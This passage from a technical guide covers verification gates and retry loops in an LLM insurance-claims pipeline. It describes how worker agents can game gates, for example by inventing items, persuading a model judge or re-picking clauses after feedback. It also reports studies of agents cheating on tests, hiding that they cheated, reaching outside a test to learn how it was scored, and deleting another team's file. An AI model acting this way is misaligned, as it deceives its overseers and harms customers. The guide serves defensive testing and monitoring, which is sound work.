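| No items on this page | Code looks for amounts in the page's recognised text |
| Amount not legible | A person reads the page |

Extract can't get an unreadable item past the third check with filler, but it can create a lot of work for reviewers. The insurer should therefore compare how often Extract gives this reason with how often reviewers agree.

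### Edits to the gate's reference data

A list of protected files stops a worker from rewriting the gate or the clause table directly, but the worker can still change what the gate accepts if the reference data grows from accepted work. Suppose the insurer saves every accepted pair of description and clause, and the gate after Match accepts any pair already saved. If the gate once accepts "dehumidifier hire" under the clause for garden equipment, it will accept the same mistake in later claims, even though Match hasn't touched a protected file.

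To prevent this, code can save a copy of the reference data when the claim arrives, with a digest to reveal changes, and the gate can read that copy. New entries should come only from claims a person has checked. The table will then grow more slowly, and the gate will send more unfamiliar descriptions to reviewers.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tests tool-using agents for direct tampering and subtler shortcuts on multi-step tasks. The agents can skip a verification step, infer the answer from nearby metadata, or alter functions that affect the evaluation. Thaman ran 13 models from four developers on separate tasks and on chains of tasks. The lowest exploit rate was 0%, for a Claude model, so a worker doesn't always take an available shortcut.

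### Persuading a model judge over several rounds

A worker can also adapt to a model judge. Suppose the judge of Draft's letters comments that one letter doesn't sound careful enough. Draft adds "we have thoroughly reviewed your policy", and the judge rates the letter higher, although its explanation of the deductible is still wrong.

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) examined this effect with essays. GPT-3.5 wrote an essay, a model judge scored it and gave written feedback, and GPT-3.5 revised it over several rounds. The researchers compared this judge's scores with ratings from a second model judge and from human experts. The judge inside the loop saw the earlier versions, while the other raters saw one essay at a time. The sign of gaming is a score that rises inside the loop while the experts' ratings stay flat or fall.

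The study found that gaming was more common when the writer and the judge saw the same history, and that GPT-3.5 gamed less when they saw different amounts of it. GPT-4 gamed less than GPT-3.5. Both models are now very old, so the study is better evidence that the mechanism exists than of how strong it is today. Another early paper, *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024), found that models that begin honestly can start reward hacking (satisfying a measure without doing the intended task) because of feedback in their context, without further training.

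The insurer should therefore start a fresh judge for each letter and show it the claim, the policy and the current draft, but not earlier drafts or scores. However, a judge with no history may reject wording that the previous judge required, and the loop may cycle between two versions. Code can keep a list of past objections and check it for such cycles without showing it to the judge.

The insurer can also test for persuasion by showing a person the first and last drafts of some letters in random order. If the person doesn't usually prefer the last draft, the extra rounds are getting letters past the judge without making them better for the customer. Requiring the letter to pass a code gate too limits the damage, but only for errors that code can detect.

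### Changing the specification upstream

All of these forms can occur within a single stage. A return loop adds another form because one stage's output is also the next stage's specification.

In the policy that caps each appliance at $500, Match puts the $620 dishwasher under the appliance clause, but Assess doesn't apply the cap and pays $3,500 instead of $3,380. The gate rejects the payment because it exceeds what Match's clauses allow, and the router sends the claim back to Match with that message. Match moves the dishwasher to the clause for fitted kitchens, which has no cap. Assess calculates $3,500 again, and this time the gate passes it, so the insurer overpays by $120.

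In this example, Match changed only its own output, which it is allowed to write, and nobody edited the gate, so a list of protected files wouldn't reveal anything. In a pipeline without returns, Match chooses the clause before anyone has calculated a payment, so it can't choose one to suit the result.

A return loop can also lead two stages to a wrong result. Suppose Match finds no clause for "equipment hire, $230", and its gate sends the list back to Extract. Extract removes that item and raises flooring from $1,800 to $2,030. All four remaining items now have a clause and the total is still $4,000, so the list passes both gates. If the policy limits flooring to $1,800, the customer loses the $230.

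A gate that tests only whether Extract's list and Match's list agree will accept any pair that does, even one that is wrong about the original claim. Without returns, Extract's list is fixed while Match works, so Match has to fit its own list to it. With returns, both lists can change, so the loop can continue until it finds some pair that agrees, and a wrong pair may be easier to find than the right one.

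A test against the original, x, rules out every pair that contradicts it, and x doesn't change from round to round. In the flooring example, the contract requires each amount to appear in a quoted passage from an invoice. No invoice contains $2,030, so the gate after Extract rejects the merged item.

Before Extract runs, ordinary code should save the form, the uploads, the policy wording and the contract version. Every gate in every return round should read those copies. If the insurer compares Assess's result only with the latest output of Match, the reference changes whenever that output does.

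A fixed reference may itself be wrong. If the customer typed $4,000 but the invoices add up to $3,900, an accurate list of items will fail the sum check, while a list with an invented $100 item might pass. Extract therefore needs a way to report that the form and the invoices disagree. A person can then correct the total, save it as a new version and run all the stages again.

The other weakness is that the original doesn't settle every question. The invoice lists a "dishwasher", but it's hard to determine in code whether a built-in dishwasher counts as an appliance or part of a fitted kitchen. For such cases, the insurer could have a judge compare the item with the two clauses without seeing the payment. It could also send a claim to a person whenever moving an item to a different clause in a return round changes the payment. Some of those changes will be genuine repairs, so this rule adds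 to the reviewers' work.

The wording of the message to Match also matters. "The payment exceeds the cap" reveals which result to avoid, while "Check the clause for item 3 against the policy's definitions" directs Match back to the source without revealing the result.

Workers may also copy each other's shortcuts. In November 2026, Newsroom America reported on Harvard-affiliated research in which 94% of coding agents broke the rules after seeing another agent's accepted shortcut, compared with 4% of those that had seen only legitimate work. The site is an automated newsroom, so the figures may be unreliable, but they are a reason not to fill a worker's context with other workers' accepted output.

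### How often agents cheat

Current models differ enormously in how often they take shortcuts. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company launched in December 2026, measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks. It averages this share over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the scenarios cover 11 environments, and each variant runs five times. These are some of the results for the 20 models:

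| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences in the ranking mean little. The gap between 4% and 50% is much too large to be noise. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, but it pays for the public tests itself.

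The rates also include behavior other than gaming a gate. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files and deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using. An insurer can't learn from the table how often Extract would invent an item, but can use it to decide which models to try first and to see that a newer version may behave quite differently from an older one by the same developer.

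In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured attempts to cheat in its cybersecurity tests, where an agent has to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated system. An agent cheats if it goes outside the permitted scope or breaks a rule. No prompt encouraged cheating. A language model read the record of each run and flagged violations. AISI treats the results as lower bounds because this monitor can miss some violations.

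All five models tried to cheat at least once. GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), according to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese press report on the study. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 60 runs and GPT-5.5 in 54. Differences of that size between the three OpenAI models could be due to chance. Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate, 7.8%.

A configuration error left one task in that study with no honest solution. Instead of stopping, the model wrote and ran code that contacted internet services outside AISI's systems, which set off a security alert but did no damage. This single case doesn't show how often models do this, but it resembles the illegible invoice for which the contract requires an amount.

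Asking the worker whether it cheated is not a reliable check. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that models that had cheated often didn't admit it when AISI questioned them, and described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Reading the models' written reasoning didn't reveal every case either. AISI adds that none of this implies a human-like intention to deceive.

Some agents also look for information about the check. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in August that they were mainly trying to learn how their test was scored.

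Instructions are a weak defence against shortcuts that nobody has thought of. To test this, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants detectable shortcuts in realistic terminal and coding tasks, so that software can identify cheating without a human or model judge. The experiment varies how much the prompt reveals about the shortcut, and some prompts don't anticipate it. An insurer could run a similar test with a claim whose only missing invoice is unreadable, since any complete list that passes must contain an invented amount.

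Evidence of gaming outside tests comes mostly from users' complaints. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts. A model labelled 217 of them as reward hacking, 87 as faked measurements and 45 as tampering with tests, and one report can have several labels. The reports are unverified, and nobody knows how many runs went without incident, so they show which kinds of gaming users notice but not how common gaming is.

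### What a rejection gives away

A detailed rejection helps a stage correct its work but also shows it how to pass without doing so. The size of this effect depends on the gate's rule. Suppose the gate accepts any sum within $80 of the form's total, which Extract can't see. If Extract stops reading invoices and guesses totals between $0 and $10,000, each guess covers a range of $160, so 63 evenly spaced guesses cover every possibility.

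| Message after a failed guess | Guesses needed at most | Chance of passing within three guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 63 | 5% |
| Too low, or too high | 6 | 11% |
| The form has $4,000 | 2 | 100% |

The chances hold if all 63 ranges are equally likely. With "too low" or "too high" as feedback, Extract can halve the remaining ranges with each guess, so three guesses cover seven ranges and six cover all 63.

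A bare rejection reveals the least about the checks, but it also gives Extract the least help in finding the dehumidifier. The insurer can avoid much of this conflict by separating rules that a worker can satisfy only by doing the job from rules that tend to go with a good result. "Every amount needs a quotation from the page it came from" is close to the job itself, so knowing the rule does little to help Extract game it. The form's total is a proxy, because Extract can make any list match it. The insurer can tell Extract that no item comes from page 6 without mentioning the missing $230.

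NIST describes a similar problem, solution contamination, in tests of AI agents. An agent solves a task by using information that it wasn't supposed to have and wouldn't have in a realistic setting. The form's total is that kind of information for Extract. Code can remove the total from the copy of the form that Extract reads and keep it for the gate. This helps only if the total doesn't appear elsewhere in the uploads, for instance in a covering letter.

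Withholding detail may do little harm, as in Park and Choi's pilot, which used verdicts without explanations. Extract's task may be different, since the message "no item comes from page 6" points it to a specific page. The insurer's trial of blind and informed retries should therefore also count invented items.

### A stopping rule for workers that adapt

Most calculations of how much bad work passes a gate assume that the worker doesn't adapt. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2026) gives a method for deciding when to accept an attempt without that assumption. The method keeps the expected share of wrong accepted results below a chosen level, however the worker responds to feedback within a run.

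The method needs a score from the gate for each attempt, as well as records of past runs in which someone has marked every attempt right or wrong. Take the insurer's Extract stage with at most T attempts per claim and a target error rate of δ. If the pipeline needs one accepted list, the basic version works as follows:

1. Extract makes its t-th attempt, and the gate scores it. The method may also use the scores of the last few attempts.
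2. From the past runs, software estimates L, which is how many times more likely such scores are for a right list than for a wrong one.
3. It compares the new attempt with the wrong t-th attempts from past runs. If there are N − 1 of those, it calculates

E = N × L(new) / (L(new) + the sum of L over the past wrong attempts).

4. If E is at least T/δ, the pipeline accepts the list. Otherwise Extract tries again, until it runs out of attempts.

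The formula for E works like a bet. Someone shuffles the new attempt in among the past wrong ones, and a player divides $1 among the N positions. The player gets back N times the amount placed on the new attempt. If the new attempt is also wrong, nothing distinguishes it from the rest, so the player gets back at most $1 on average.

A quantity that can't be negative and averages at most 1 reaches T/δ with probability at most δ/T. The chance that a wrong list reaches the threshold at least once in T attempts is therefore at most T × δ/T = δ. This sum is valid even if each attempt depends on all the earlier ones, so the worker may adapt.

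Comparing a score with those from past attempts of the same number accounts for gaming. Suppose Extract has usually learned by its third attempt to produce wrong lists that score high. Wrong third attempts in past runs will then have high scores too, so a high score on a new third attempt is weak evidence that the list is correct.

#### What the guarantee costs

With three attempts and a 5% target, E has to reach 3/0.05 = 60. E can't exceed N, so the insurer needs at least 59 past wrong lists for each attempt number, and in practice more. If 10% of first attempts are wrong, the insurer has to check about 590 claims to collect 59 wrong lists for the first attempt.

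A gate that outputs only pass or reject has another problem. If it passes 95% of right lists and 20% of wrong ones, L for a pass is 4.75. With many past runs, E is also about 4.75, so the basic rule would never accept anything.

Hegazy and colleagues therefore add a calibration step that lowers the threshold. It uses another set of labelled runs to find the most lenient threshold that still meets the target, allowing for the worst possible result on the new run. In the simplest case, the insurer tries its most lenient threshold on 100 labelled claims, counts those that end with a wrong accepted list, and adds one. That number divided by 101 must be at most 5%, so at most four claims can go wrong. For a simple pass-or-reject gate, this amounts to running the whole loop on claims with known answers and measuring how often it goes wrong.

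Suppose the insurer uses 100 claims for the comparison and 100 for the calibration, with three attempts on each. Someone then has to check 600 lists, which takes 150 hours at 15 minutes a list.

The guarantee limits the share of all runs that return something wrong, and a run that returns nothing counts as harmless. If the pipeline accepts a list for only half the claims, a 5% target allows up to 10% of the accepted lists to be wrong. The guarantee is also an average over claims, so the error rate could be much higher for handwritten invoices than for typed ones.

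The guarantee also requires past and future runs to come from the same source. Extract may adapt within a claim, but if the insurer changes the model, the prompt, the gate or the feedback, the old records no longer support the guarantee. They also stop supporting it if fraudulent customers learn what gets through, or if a memory carries lessons from one claim to the next. Hegazy and colleagues name this as a limitation, and extending their full method to changing conditions is an open problem.

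#### Results in simulations and protein design

Hegazy and colleagues first tried the method on an artificial problem in which high scores gradually stop indicating right answers. A simulated worker moved towards high scores for 50 rounds, while the gate's reward shifted from the right target to a neighbouring one. They used 100 labelled runs for the comparison and 500 for the calibration, tested the rule on another 350, and repeated everything 20 times. The calibrated rule's error averaged 8.2%, against a target of 10%. The uncalibrated rule's error stayed far below its target, so the rule was safe but accepted too rarely.

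Their more realistic test was a protein-design loop of 30 rounds. In each round after the first, a generator made four new designs and four based on the previous winner. A program that predicts protein structures with little compute scored them, and AlphaFold 3, which needs more compute, served as the standard for whether a design was right. Each of two generators needed 300 labelled runs. Raising the error target increased both the number of designs returned and the observed error. AlphaFold 3 is itself a model, so the labels show agreement with a better predictor, not success in a laboratory.

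Labelling is practical in that setting because a program does it. If an insurer needs staff to read every list, the method makes most sense for a loop that handles many similar claims and seldom changes.

### Held-out checks, rotating checks and attempt limits

Simpler defences restrict what the worker can learn. A held-out check runs once, after the last gate, and never sends feedback into the loop. The insurer could have a separate text-recognition program total the invoices and compare the result with the letter. If they didn't match, the claim would go to a person instead of back to Extract.

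However, the check finds errors only after all four stages have run. It also stops being held out if a failure starts another return round, because the worker then learns at least whether it passed. Developers can also overfit to the check by adjusting prompts until its failures disappear. Results on a familiar test can be misleading. After Bhardwaj and colleagues repaired their gates using one collection of defects, the gates accepted none of those defects, but they still accepted defects from a new family 23.3% of the time.

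Rotating checks make it harder to fit work to any one rule, but in a loop they can let wrong work pass on a retry. Suppose a list breaks one of ten rules and the gate tests five of the ten at random, so the list has a 50% chance of passing. If the gate redraws the five rules for each attempt, Extract can submit the same list up to three times and have a 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, chance of passing. If the gate draws once per claim and keeps those rules, the chance stays at 50%. Testing all ten rules would stop the list every time.

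Random selection is therefore useful mainly for checks that take too much work to run on every claim, such as having a person read the invoices. The insurer should select claims for these checks after the loop has finished, so that a claim can't avoid selection through another attempt. Replacing old checks with new ones is still worth doing, but each new check can reject good work until the insurer has tested it.

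A limit on attempts reduces the number of messages and the chances to exploit them. With bare rejections, three guesses at the form's total succeed only 5% of the time. But a limit doesn't help with a vacuous gate, which passes a deleted item on the first attempt, and a low limit also cuts off workers that are making genuine repairs. Claims that are cut off go to reviewers, who can easily recognise a list that reaches $4,000 only after Extract adds an item without an invoice, if the record includes the earlier versions.

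## Testing the gates and monitoring the loop

The calculations for the claims pipeline assume that each gate passes 20% of bad work and rejects 5% of good work. Those figures are illustrative, so the insurer has to measure its own. The most direct way is to take good work, damage it in known ways, run the gate on the damaged copies and count how many pass. Software engineers do the same thing in mutation testing, where they plant bugs in a program to find out whether its tests catch them.

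### Damaging good work on purpose

To test the gate, a person can first confirm that 100 of Extract's lists are correct. Code can then damage each list by removing an item, swapping two amounts, or replacing a quotation with text from another page. The share of damaged lists that pass is an estimate of the gate's false-accept rate. The test also needs harmless changes, such as reordering the items, because a gate that rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

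*Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) tested several checkers on mathematical planning models with planted errors. A Qwen-based judge caught 87.1% of the errors but also flagged 53.3% of the correct models. A set of coded tests caught only 47.7% of the errors. It flagged no correct models, but only because the researchers had chosen correct models that already passed the tests. The insurer would make the same mistake if it took its good lists only from those the gate had accepted, so it should include lists that the gate rejected and a person found correct.

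Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the gates in their catalogue of 69 loops this way. They took three precautions because a gate's author tends to think of the kinds of damage the gate already catches.

1. **Mechanical damage.** A program emptied files, filled them with spaces or replaced their contents with filler text. It had no access to the gates. An automatic test read the program's source code and failed if the program imported a gate, opened a gate's source code, treated particular loops differently or started another program.
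2. **Damage written by models.** Five AI agents saw a loop's stated purpose and a finished piece of work, but not the gate. They tried to satisfy the wording of the requirement while defeating its intent. In one confidentiality agreement, the required heading stayed in place but the text below it negated the obligation.
3. **Labels fixed by the edit.** The type of edit determined whether a copy counted as good or bad before any gate ran. If the researchers had instead discarded every damaged copy that a gate passed, on the theory that the damage must be harmless, the false-accept rate would always have been zero.

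The agents' edits exposed 16 defects. Four were in a loop that required a test for every program module. The mechanical edits couldn't test that requirement because each changed only one file, and the requirement concerned the relation between two files.

The researchers recorded 47 gate defects in a catalogue that had passed review. Twenty gates accepted bad work, and another 14 defects were in gates that still did so after a partial repair. Eleven gates returned "cannot judge" when they should have rejected the work, and two rejected good work. The measuring program was also defective. At first it could run only one kind of gate, so it covered 34 of the 57 loops, and the other 23 didn't appear in any count.

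After the repairs, the gates accepted none of 209 damaged items and rejected none of 62 harmlessly changed ones. With samples of that size, the true false-accept rate could be as high as 1.8%, and the false-reject rate as high as 5.8%.

### When a clean score means the tests are used up

The researchers had used the same damage to find the defects and to score the repaired gates. To test whether the zero result held for other damage, they froze the gates and tried a new kind. The earlier mechanical edits had destroyed whole files, while the new ones kept each file's structure but removed its content, leaving headings without text, records with empty fields and functions that did nothing. The gates accepted 14 of 60 such items (23.3%, with a 95% interval from 14.4% to 35.4%).

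Three of the 14 came from a fault the researchers had already repaired in one gate, which had accepted an operations manual with headings and no text. Three other gates still had the same fault, and one of them accepted a data-processing agreement whose clauses were all empty. The old edits couldn't expose this fault because they deleted the headings along with the text.

The new labels also contained errors. The gates at first seemed to accept 21 of 67 damaged items, but seven of those 21 turned out to be good work. For example, one loop required tests to contain no fixed pauses, and emptying the tests met that requirement. Excluding the seven leaves 14 of 60, or 23.3%. The true rate could be somewhat higher, because the researchers reviewed only the items that passed, so any mislabelled items among the 46 rejected ones would have stayed in the count.

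If no damaged inputs get past a repaired gate, that may mean only that this set of inputs can't reveal any more faults. Adding more damage of the same kind won't help much. If the insurer improved its gate using lists with missing items, it should next try lists in which two items have been merged, or in which an amount comes from a quotation instead of an invoice. It should also keep one kind of damage out of its tests until the gate is finished.

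Bhardwaj and colleagues wrote the loops, the gates and the mechanical edits themselves, so the 23.3% applies to their gates and can't predict how the insurer's will perform. The program had no access to the gates' code, but the researchers could still remember what the gates checked. For each gate, the insurer should ask someone who hasn't worked on it to choose the damage used to test it.

### Damaging the gate

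Feeding a gate damaged work shows what it accepts today, but a later change to the code may disable one of its checks without anyone noticing. Hill (2026), in *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, checked whether tests would catch such a change in a gate that verifies the evidence files behind published results. The gate's code contained 112 statements that could refuse a file. Hill deleted them one at a time and reran the tests, and for 75 of them every test still passed.

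Repairing four known faults and testing those repairs hardly helped. The tests had protected 37 of 112 refusals. The repairs added seven more refusal statements, and the tests then protected 39 of 119. Writing a test for each refusal raised the number to 112, but that improvement was almost guaranteed because each new test targeted a particular deletion. Hill studied only one system, his own, and reports seven occasions when his measuring tools showed success without having measured anything.

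The insurer can apply the idea by keeping one bad list for each check in the contract, with a fault that only that check should catch. If someone breaks the check that each quotation appears on the page it cites, the list with a false quotation passes the gate, so the test fails.

### Testing the loop with planted faults

Even if the gates work well, the router may send a rejected claim to the wrong stage, or the rerun may not repair it. The insurer should therefore plant a fault at each handoff and record whether a gate caught it, whether the claim went back to the right stage, whether the rerun repaired it, and whether the run stopped within its budget.

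These are worth recording separately because a fault can be detected without being corrected. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines 95 failed runs by teams of agents. Detection occurred in a third of the runs but never led to the faulty information being removed. The sample contained only failures, so it left out runs that recovered after a detection.

Suppose the insurer removes one item from the list in each of 50 claims. The gates catch 45 of the faults, the router sends 36 of those claims to Extract, and 33 end with the right payment. The overall success rate is 66%, but the separate counts show that routing lost the most claims.

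#### Choosing realistic faults

The planted fault should resemble a real mistake. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) calls for changing one fact, date or quantity with a small, fluent edit, preserving everything else and recording the change. Deleting a whole message is simpler to program, but it tests a much easier case.

In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the difference using 15,882 faults in messages between agents. Among failures with complete records, 20.7% were silent, meaning the run continued with no immediate sign of trouble. The share was 76.2% when a well-formed message had lost part of its content, as with the missing dehumidifier, and zero when a message carrying evidence to the next agent never arrived.

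They also checked that each fault had reached its target. In the main experiment, 318 of the 16,200 planned faults never did. If the insurer counted such runs as successes, it would credit the pipeline with surviving faults that never occurred.

A run can also fail for reasons unrelated to the planted fault. Bhardwaj and colleagues almost reported that one company's agent failed every loop in a test, but the agent had been saving its work in a folder that the gate didn't read.

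#### Comparing with runs that have no fault

Each faulty run needs a comparison with the same claim and pipeline without the fault. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, planted a wrong result in the first stage of a four-stage maths pipeline. These are the results for Qwen3-14B on 120 problems:

| What later stages receive | Accuracy without the fault | Accuracy with the fault | Share retained |
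|---|---|---|---|
| Only the previous stage's output | 56.7% | 20.8% | 37% |
| The original problem as well | 86.7% | 60.0% | 69% |

Comparing the 60.0% with the 56.7% would have made the pipeline seem to retain 106% of its accuracy, as if the fault had helped. Showing the problem to later stages improved accuracy with and without the fault, so each configuration needs its own fault-free baseline. All four models in the study were fairly small and ran without extended reasoning.

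The insurer should run each claim several times without a planted fault, because agents vary from run to run. Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues built a tool that records planted faults in the same trace as ordinary steps, which makes clean and faulty runs easy to compare (*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, 2026). When they delayed one message by a second in ChatDev, a team of software-writing agents, runs took 59 seconds longer on average, though the median increase was 6.6 seconds. The delay did not change any text, so much of the increase may have been ordinary variation.

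#### A test table for the claims pipeline

Planting a fault just before a working gate tests only that gate and a retry. To test a return round, the insurer has to switch off the nearest gate so that a later one catches the fault. The insurer can plant the fault once to test whether the loop can repair it, or in every round to test whether the loop stops.

| Planted fault | Gate that should react | Where the claim should go | Correct ending |
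|---|---|---|---|
| The dehumidifier disappears from Extract's list | After Extract | Extract | Five items on the second attempt |
| The same, with the gate after Extract switched off | After Assess | Extract | $3,500 after one return round |
| The same in every round, with that gate off | After Assess | Extract twice, then a person | No payment, and no third return |
| Match links the flooring to clause 14.7, which doesn't exist | After Match | Match | A real clause that covers flooring |
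| Assess subtracts the deductible twice and gets $3,000 | After Assess | Assess | $3,500 without a return round |
| The letter offers $5,300 | After Draft | Draft | A letter that offers $3,500 |
| The clause table has a missing bracket | After Match, with "cannot judge" | A person | No new attempt by Match |

With a limit of two returns, the recurring fault should end the run after nine attempts if nothing else goes wrong, because Extract, Match and Assess each run once per round for three rounds. A tenth attempt would mean the program had failed to count a return.

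### What to log and watch

Once the pipeline handles real claims, the log should record each attempt's claim, stage, round, cost, verdict and any failed rule, along with the versions of the worker and the gate. The insurer can then calculate seven measures:

| Measure | What a rise may mean | What a fall may mean |
|---|---|---|
| First-pass acceptance: share of first attempts that pass | A better worker, easier claims, or a gate that no longer checks much | A worse worker, harder claims, or a gate that rejects good work |
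| Share of attempts rejected at each handoff | A fault in that stage or its input, or a stricter gate | A real repair, a weaker gate, or gaming |
| Attempts per acceptance | Unhelpful feedback or claims the worker can't do | Better feedback, or a worker that has learned to fit the check |
| Return rounds per claim | An early gate that misses errors, or a router that picks the wrong stage | Better early gates, or later gates that miss errors |
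| Claims stopped by the budget | A contract that nothing can satisfy, or two conflicting gates | A repaired rule, a higher limit, or bad work that now passes |
| Cost per accepted letter, including failed claims | More retries, longer prompts or more expensive models | A more efficient pipeline, or checks that no longer run |
| "Cannot judge" verdicts | A missing file, a service outage or a broken gate | A repair, or crashes that the program now counts as rejections |

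Looking at several measures together usually narrows down the cause. If first-pass acceptance at Match drops on the day the insurer installs a new clause table, the table is the first thing to check. Rejections concentrated at one handoff may also mean that the stage does too much. Wang and colleagues used this pattern to decide where to split the stages of UCAgent.

A falling reject rate is easy to misread. With the illustrative error rates, the gate after Extract rejects 12.5% of first attempts, and 2.3% of the lists it accepts are wrong. Suppose the reject rate drops to 8.5%. Extract may have improved, getting 4.7% of claims wrong instead of 10%, so that only 1.0% of accepted lists are wrong. Or it may still get 10% wrong but shape half of those wrong lists to pass the check, which makes 6.6% of accepted lists wrong. The reject rate is the same in both cases, so the insurer has to examine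 some accepted lists to find out which one it is.

In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) recommends tracking how well a gate's scores agree with independent judgments of quality on a fixed set of tasks. If scores rise while the agreement weakens, the scores are no longer good evidence of quality. Jarmak built an alarm for this pattern in software migration, but it has not yet run on live data.

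A gate can also get worse while its code stays the same. Bhardwaj and colleagues distinguish a stale gate, which rejects good work because its reference data is old, from a hollow one, which still runs but no longer restricts anything. Customers and staff will complain about a stale gate, but a hollow gate is much harder to notice. For example, the gate after Draft may look for clause numbers written as "14.7". If Draft starts writing "14(7)", the gate finds no clause numbers and therefore no wrong ones. Bhardwaj and colleagues propose running a fixed collection of damaged work through the gates after every change to the system. To catch this fault, the insurer would have to make the damaged letters from Draft's latest output, since old letters would still use the old format.

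### Auditing a sample

An audit measures how often real errors get through, which planted damage can't do. The insurer takes a random sample of accepted letters, and a person compares each with the original claim without knowing how many attempts it took. If the reviewer finds no errors in n letters, the highest plausible error rate p follows in three steps:

1. If a share p of all accepted letters is wrong, the chance that n random letters are all right is (1 − p)ⁿ.
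2. Set this chance to 5%. If the true rate were any higher, a clean sample would occur less than 5% of the time.
3. For small p, this gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

If a sample of 300 accepted letters contains no wrong ones, the insurer can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of all accepted letters are wrong. The actual rate may be much lower. One wrong letter in the sample would raise the limit to about 1.6%, and two to about 2.1%. ASTM standard E2334 (2023) covers samples that contain no defects.

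When the batch is small, a somewhat smaller sample is enough. *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit* (Rivest, 2006) gives a sample size of about N(1 − e^(−3/b)) for a 95% chance of finding at least one bad item in a batch of N that contains b or more. For a month's batch of 1,000 letters with ten or more bad ones, that is 259 letters. Reviewing them at 15 minutes each takes about 65 hours, compared with 75 for a sample of 300.

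These limits assume that the reviewer catches every error. If the reviewer misses one wrong letter in five, the limit from a clean sample of 300 rises to 1.25%. The limits also apply only to the average error rate across all letters. Letters for handwritten claims and letters that passed on a late attempt are likely to have more errors, so the insurer should sample each group separately. A clean sample of 100 letters for handwritten claims would put an upper limit of about 3% on their error rate.

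Rejected work needs an audit too, because gate authors seem to overlook gates that are too strict. Before building their instrument, Bhardwaj and colleagues found six defects by hand, four false accepts and two false rejects. The gates' documentation mentioned three of the false accepts but neither of the false rejects. Six cases are too few to estimate a rate, but an author who knew about a false reject would probably have fixed it.

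The results of such an audit are easy to misread. Among 1,000 first attempts by Extract, the illustrative gate rejects 80 bad lists and 45 good ones. A reviewer would find that 36% of the rejected lists are good (45 of 125), even though the gate rejects only 5% of good lists (45 of 900). To get the gate's error rates, the insurer has to combine the audits of accepted and rejected lists. If 20 of 875 accepted lists are bad and 45 of 125 rejected lists are good, the gate passed 20 of 100 bad lists and rejected 45 of 900 good ones.

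### Retried checks and retried work

A flaky check can give different verdicts on the same work. Judges vary in how flaky they are:

| Study | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) | Gemini 2.5 Pro compared 50 pairs of answers ten times each, with its randomness setting at zero | Verdicts flipped 6.4% of the time on average, and 20% of pairs got mixed verdicts |
| *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) | Repeated comparisons of the same answers on 29 tasks | Verdicts flipped 13.6% of the time on average |
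| *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) | Claude Opus 4.8 judged 774 reports by agents eight times each | A single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time |

The judges in the first two studies had to choose the better of two answers, which may be close in quality. In the third, they had to decide whether an agent had admitted that its work was incomplete, which is a more definite question. The studies also used different measures, so their figures aren't directly comparable. The insurer can test its own judge by submitting 50 letters, including some borderline ones, ten times each.

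Checks that don't use models can be flaky too. Jarmak cites a study by Ge and Zhang of automated checks on 1,960 Java projects. Developers reran only 3.2% of builds without changing the code, but 67.7% of those builds had a different outcome when rerun. Developers mostly rerun checks they already distrust, so the rate for all builds is probably much lower.

The log has to show whether the pipeline repeated the work or only the check. In this example, the judge rejects both letters and then passes both:

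| Claim | Version of the letter | Run of the judge | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1042 | 1 | 1 | Reject |
| 1042 | 1 | 2 | Pass |
| 1043 | 1 | 1 | Reject |
| 1043 | 2 | 1 | Pass |

Draft revised the letter for claim 1043 but not the one for claim 1042. If the log recorded only "accepted on the second attempt" for both, Draft would appear to have made two repairs, and readers couldn't tell that the judge had given different verdicts on the same letter. Jarmak therefore gives every run of a check its own number and links that run to the version of the work it checked.

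The distinction also determines when the pipeline may rerun a judge. It may do so if the judge's service timed out, but it shouldn't do so in the hope of a pass after the judge has rejected the letter. If the insurer wants several opinions, it should set the number of runs and the voting rule in advance.

A broken test program can also make good work look bad. In *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), 0.7% to 2.3% of the tests written by an AI verifier were wrong, mostly because they required behavior that the specification left open. The researchers' own test program caused more errors. It reported a failure for every test that ran with several sets of inputs, and the researchers noticed only when the agent that had written the software disputed the results.

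### When to tighten, loosen or remove a check

If the audit of accepted letters finds the same error several times, the insurer should add or tighten a rule. It should first test the change on both the errors and confirmed good work, because a stricter rule may reject more good claims. If the audit of rejected lists finds that one rule causes most of the false rejects, the insurer should loosen or repair it.

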